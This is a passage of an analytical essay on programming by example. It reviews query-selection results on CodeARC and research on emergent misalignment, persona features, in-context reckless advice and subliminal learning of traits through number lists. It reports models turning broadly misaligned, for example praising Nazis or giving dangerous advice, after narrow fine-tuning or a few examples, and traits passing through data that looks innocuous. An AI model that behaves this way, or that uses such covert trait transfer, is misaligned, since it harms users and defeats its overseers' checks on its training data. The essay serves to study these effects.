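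Stopping early is reasonable if the prior is well calibrated, meaning that people want A in about three-quarters of such cases. Chan and Cotterell tested this on the benchmark from *CodeARC* (2025), in which a language model must work out a hidden Python function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. They used 1,114 functions, ranging from beginners' exercises to competition problems. The next table compares their method with letting the model choose its own questions and decide when to stop. Each run started with ten examples and could use up to 30.

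| Model | Correct when the model chooses | Correct with Chan and Cotterell's method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4% | 22.6% |

The method improved results for five of the six models, by up to 22 percentage points, but worsened them for Ministral. All six are small open models, so these success rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

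In runs that started with one example, the method did 2 to 12 points better by asking questions than by returning the heaviest class without asking any. Random questions led to about as many correct programs as the questions the method chose, but took roughly one more example per run.

The main limit was the language model. With one starting example, between 13% and 49% of runs, depending on the model, ended because no sampled program fitted all the answers. In another 34% to 63%, the machine settled on a wrong program. For every model, the most heavily weighted class of programs contained the target far less often than its weight implied, so the machine often stopped too soon. Runs that returned a program had used fewer than three examples on average. Chan and Cotterell point out that the prior might match what people want better than it matches the functions in CodeARC.

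### What still comes from people

Letting the machine choose the inputs supports the third premise but offers little support for the second, because the preference among programs usually still comes from people. Chan and Cotterell's prior comes from a language model. Tiwari and colleagues use a ranking, and they note that engineers often build rankings by combining machine learning with manual adjustments based on user feedback.

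The inputs on which the machine compares programs also carry human information. People wrote the rows of a spreadsheet. Chan and Cotterell had a language model write the sample after showing it ten example inputs for each function. The sample determines which differences between programs the machine can detect. If it contained only two-word names, programs A and D would be in the same class and no question could distinguish them. A designer could avoid human information by drawing strings at random, but hardly any would look like names, and the user would have to decide how to abbreviate strings like "q7}x".

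Jha and colleagues' method comes closest to satisfying both premises. The machine needs no prior if the user keeps answering until one program is left, and the operations in a language for manipulating bits depend little on human habits. The method works because the language is small enough to search completely and every string of bits is a sensible input. Neither condition holds when the programs are written in Python and the inputs are names.

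### Do the questions require a human model?

A machine that chooses the questions also influences what its user thinks about. Someone abbreviating a column of names may not have considered middle names until the machine asks about John Maynard Keynes. Chan and Cotterell assume that the target is fixed from the start, but this user has to decide part of it when asked. The answer could depend on the order of the questions or on the options on the screen. FlashProg takes its options from a limited number of leading programs, so they may not include what the user wants. The user can highlight the right text by hand, but might settle for the closest option.

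The machine can have this influence without a model of the user. It asks about Keynes because the candidate programs give different outputs there, and it would ask the same question if another program were supplying the answers. It would need a model of the user to choose questions for their effect on that person, for example by avoiding a row that would make the user doubt its results. Builders could produce a similar effect without such a model by keeping whichever way of asking made users most confident. In Mayer and colleagues' study, more confident users tended to make fewer errors, but the correlation was weak.

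Mistaken answers give designers a stronger reason to model the user. Chan and Cotterell's machine gives zero weight to any program that contradicts an answer, so one wrong answer permanently eliminates the program the user wants. They suggest extending the method to users who make mistakes. The machine would then need a model of the user, even if only an estimate of how often people make mistakes. A more accurate model would also predict which mistakes a particular user tends to make, and the machine could use it to predict which of its own errors that user would miss.

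## What language models infer from examples beyond the mapping

The designers of pragmatic synthesizers had to build the assumption of a helpful user into their formulas. A language model might draw conclusions about the person who wrote the examples without being designed to. It learned to predict text that people wrote, and predicting how a text continues is easier if one can tell what sort of person is writing. The third premise of the argument for examples would then fail for such a model, because it would infer something about the author from the input-output pairs, in addition to the mapping.

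Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which changes a model permanently and usually takes thousands of examples, whereas a spreadsheet user gives two or three examples that don't change the model.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with an answer. The code in the answers had security holes that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The trained model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, false answers to factual questions and dangerous medical advice. The size of this effect, called emergent misalignment, depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley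 and colleagues had selected, but 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

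The class control used the same answers, which suggests that the insecure code alone didn't cause the effect. Betley and colleagues' explanation is that a teacher's request accounts for the code without implying that whoever wrote it is malicious. The two datasets do specify different mappings, because the requests differ, but a learner that inferred only the mapping would have no reason to start praising Nazis after training on either one.

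### Guessing the author

In another experiment from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions requested the answer in an unusual format. When Dubiński and colleagues asked models trained this way for their name and requested the same format, 31% of the answers included "Hitler".

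To someone who knows Hitler's life, "answer as Hitler would" is a short rule that fits all 90 pairs. The column of state codes was similar, since two rows were enough for a model that already knew the other 48 states. In both cases, the model's knowledge of the world makes one rule much easier to find than the others, though here the rule is to imitate a person.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for something similar inside GPT-4o. They showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also causes emergent misalignment. They compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona" feature. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in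 the trained models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced features of this kind in four open models back to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The features therefore seem to represent how a certain kind of person behaves, and the model uses them to decide what to output. This goes beyond human information and fits Kumar and Garrabrant's idea of a human model fairly well.

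Harmless examples can also make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent even in unpopular tastes. A simpler possibility is that people with strange tastes are more often unpleasant characters in the text the model learned from.

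Tan and colleagues also found that they could largely prevent the effect by giving the model a reason for the bad answers during training. One instruction that worked was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which they removed before testing. Another told the model that its code often had subtle errors but that it was otherwise helpful and honest. A similar instruction that didn't mention errors had no such benefit, so the meaning of the instruction mattered. They think that an instruction that makes the answers less surprising reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behavior, and they believe the class requests worked the same way.

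### Does the model really infer a purpose?

In the class control, the stated purpose limited where the bad behaviour appeared but didn't prevent the model from learning it, at least for GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the class data and confirmed that it answered ordinary questions normally. But when they worded the questions like the class requests, mentioning that they were preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, gave almost no misaligned answers either way (0.3% with the class wording).

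Other explanations don't involve an author. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which blames excessive training, offers some support for this. It tested models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters and found that those better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more. However, Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so erosion can't fully explain the effect.

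Another possibility is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that training reduces errors faster by adjusting a model's persona than by learning the narrow behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that behaviour in the trained domain and behaviour elsewhere rise together along roughly the same line in Qwen and Llama models. If a general change is easier to learn, training could shift the model's persona because that is the easiest way to produce the answers, without the model inferring why someone wrote them.

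Nadaf tried to separate the two kinds of explanation in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the first step on the same code requested for a class, as one would expect if the purpose mattered. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets gave, and ordinary friendly chat pushed harder than either. After 375 steps, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned with the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the class requests, so the class requests, which were meant as a control, did not reduce misalignment in this model.

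In a separate test, blocking the model's persona directions throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. There is much better evidence that language models represent kinds of people, and that training on examples can activate those representations, than that the models work out what anybody intended.

### Eight examples in a prompt

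Afonin and colleagues first showed that a few examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, then asked it about other topics. In one condition the advice appeared as question-and-answer pairs followed by a new question, and in another it appeared as documents to consult.

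The next table gives the share of misaligned answers to 35 questions unrelated to money or physical risk. The last two rows come from a separate experiment.

| What the prompt contained | Money | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless advice as question-and-answer pairs | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Reckless advice as documents | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Reckless advice as documents, with an instruction to continue in the same manner | 54.3% | 54.3% |
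| Safe advice as documents, with the same instruction | 0% | 0% |

In one case, someone who had moved abroad asked about feeling isolated. After the question-and-answer pairs, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's existing social support to force them to adapt. After the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

Each pair gives an input and its desired output, so the experiment is close to programming by example. "Be reckless about money" and "be reckless about everything" both fit all eight pairs, so choosing the second requires a preference among consistent rules, as with programs A and D. The model's preference reflects a character who would naturally be reckless both with money and in other ways.

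The effect was weaker in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. With the financial advice, it was strongest in Gemini at two to eight examples and faded with more, because the model refused more often. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following could explain much of it, since continuing a pattern of bad advice means giving bad advice. But the pairs didn't specify how far the pattern extended, so Gemini had to infer that.

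Language models can also learn little of the mapping from examples in a prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 language models, including GPT-3, pairs of a text and its label. Replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy. The models mainly used the pairs to learn which labels were possible, what sort of text to expect and what format to use. These models are old, and the tasks were familiar kinds of classification that a model could recognise without correct examples. A model would need correct examples to learn an unusual way of abbreviating a column of names.

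### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from examples that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. The student often showed a preference for owls too. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

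The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. In its experiments, the trait was weak or absent when this addition was too small or too large, and it often disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those in training.

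Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this in November. The smallest addition transferred the trait best once they adjusted the learning rate for each size. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trainable. Training all the weights could also transfer the trait, but it took far more data.

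The most informative result on the third premise comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). In small models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived after the researchers replaced the teacher's replies with numbers drawn at random from the teacher's overall distribution. These numbers had no connection to the lists they were supposed to continue, so a substantial part of what the student learned about the animal came from which numbers the teacher tended to use, not from the mapping from inputs to outputs.

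Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers could convey a love of cats. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it chooses. Training the student to produce the same numbers shifts its activity in much the same direction. That direction also corresponds to loving cats in a model with the same weights, but usually not in a different model, which would explain why traits rarely pass between unrelated models. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the effect stronger, which also suggests that it depends on details of the weights that have no meaning in themselves.

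This resembles the codes that a teacher and learner can agree on to hide a message in correct examples. The numbers are acceptable answers to the request but also convey something unrelated to it, and the shared weights serve as the codebook. Here, though, nobody agreed on a code, and the training itself changes the student's preferences without the student decoding a message.

Training data can change a model's preferences even when no teacher produced it. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers. They calculated which numbers pushed a model towards a given animal and left some of the others out of the training, which was enough to change the model's favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between copies trained by the same recipe from different random starting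 points, so a number that favours elephants in one model may have no such effect in another.

### What carries over to a user with three rows

A person typing "Rashid, R" doesn't share weights with the synthesizer, and three rows are far fewer than the thousands of lists in these experiments. The outputs also leave less room for a hidden signal, because only one output is correct once the user has chosen a name and a program, whereas almost any numbers can continue a random list. Subliminal learning is a greater concern when engineers train a synthesizer on examples from another language model, as Li and Ellis did, particularly if the two models are closely related.

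The inference about character carries over better to programming by example, since it can take as few as two examples and depends on knowledge the model already has. Its effects are still limited if the synthesizer returns a program, because the program can only do what is in its code, while a model that fills in the cells directly is less restricted.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a language model, without being asked, infers a user's intentions or traits from a few input-output pairs. The closest work, *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024), had GPT-4 teach simulated students who made systematic mistakes. For example, a student who thinks that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5 has probably kept the common denominator, as one does when adding fractions. GPT-4 adapted its lessons to such mistakes somewhat, but much less well than a program designed for the purpose.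 GPT-4 was also given a list of the possible types of student and told to work out which one it was teaching, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do unprompted.

A direct test could give a model two sets of rows that fit the same program but suggest different users, then check whether it fills in the other cells differently. The results might be hard to interpret. Suppose a user types "GREY JACKET" next to "gray jacket", and the model turns "aluminum ladder" into "ALUMINIUM LADDER". It may have inferred that the user is British, or it may have inferred the rule "use capitals and British spelling" without inferring anything about the user. Both would give the same output, which the user would probably be happy with.
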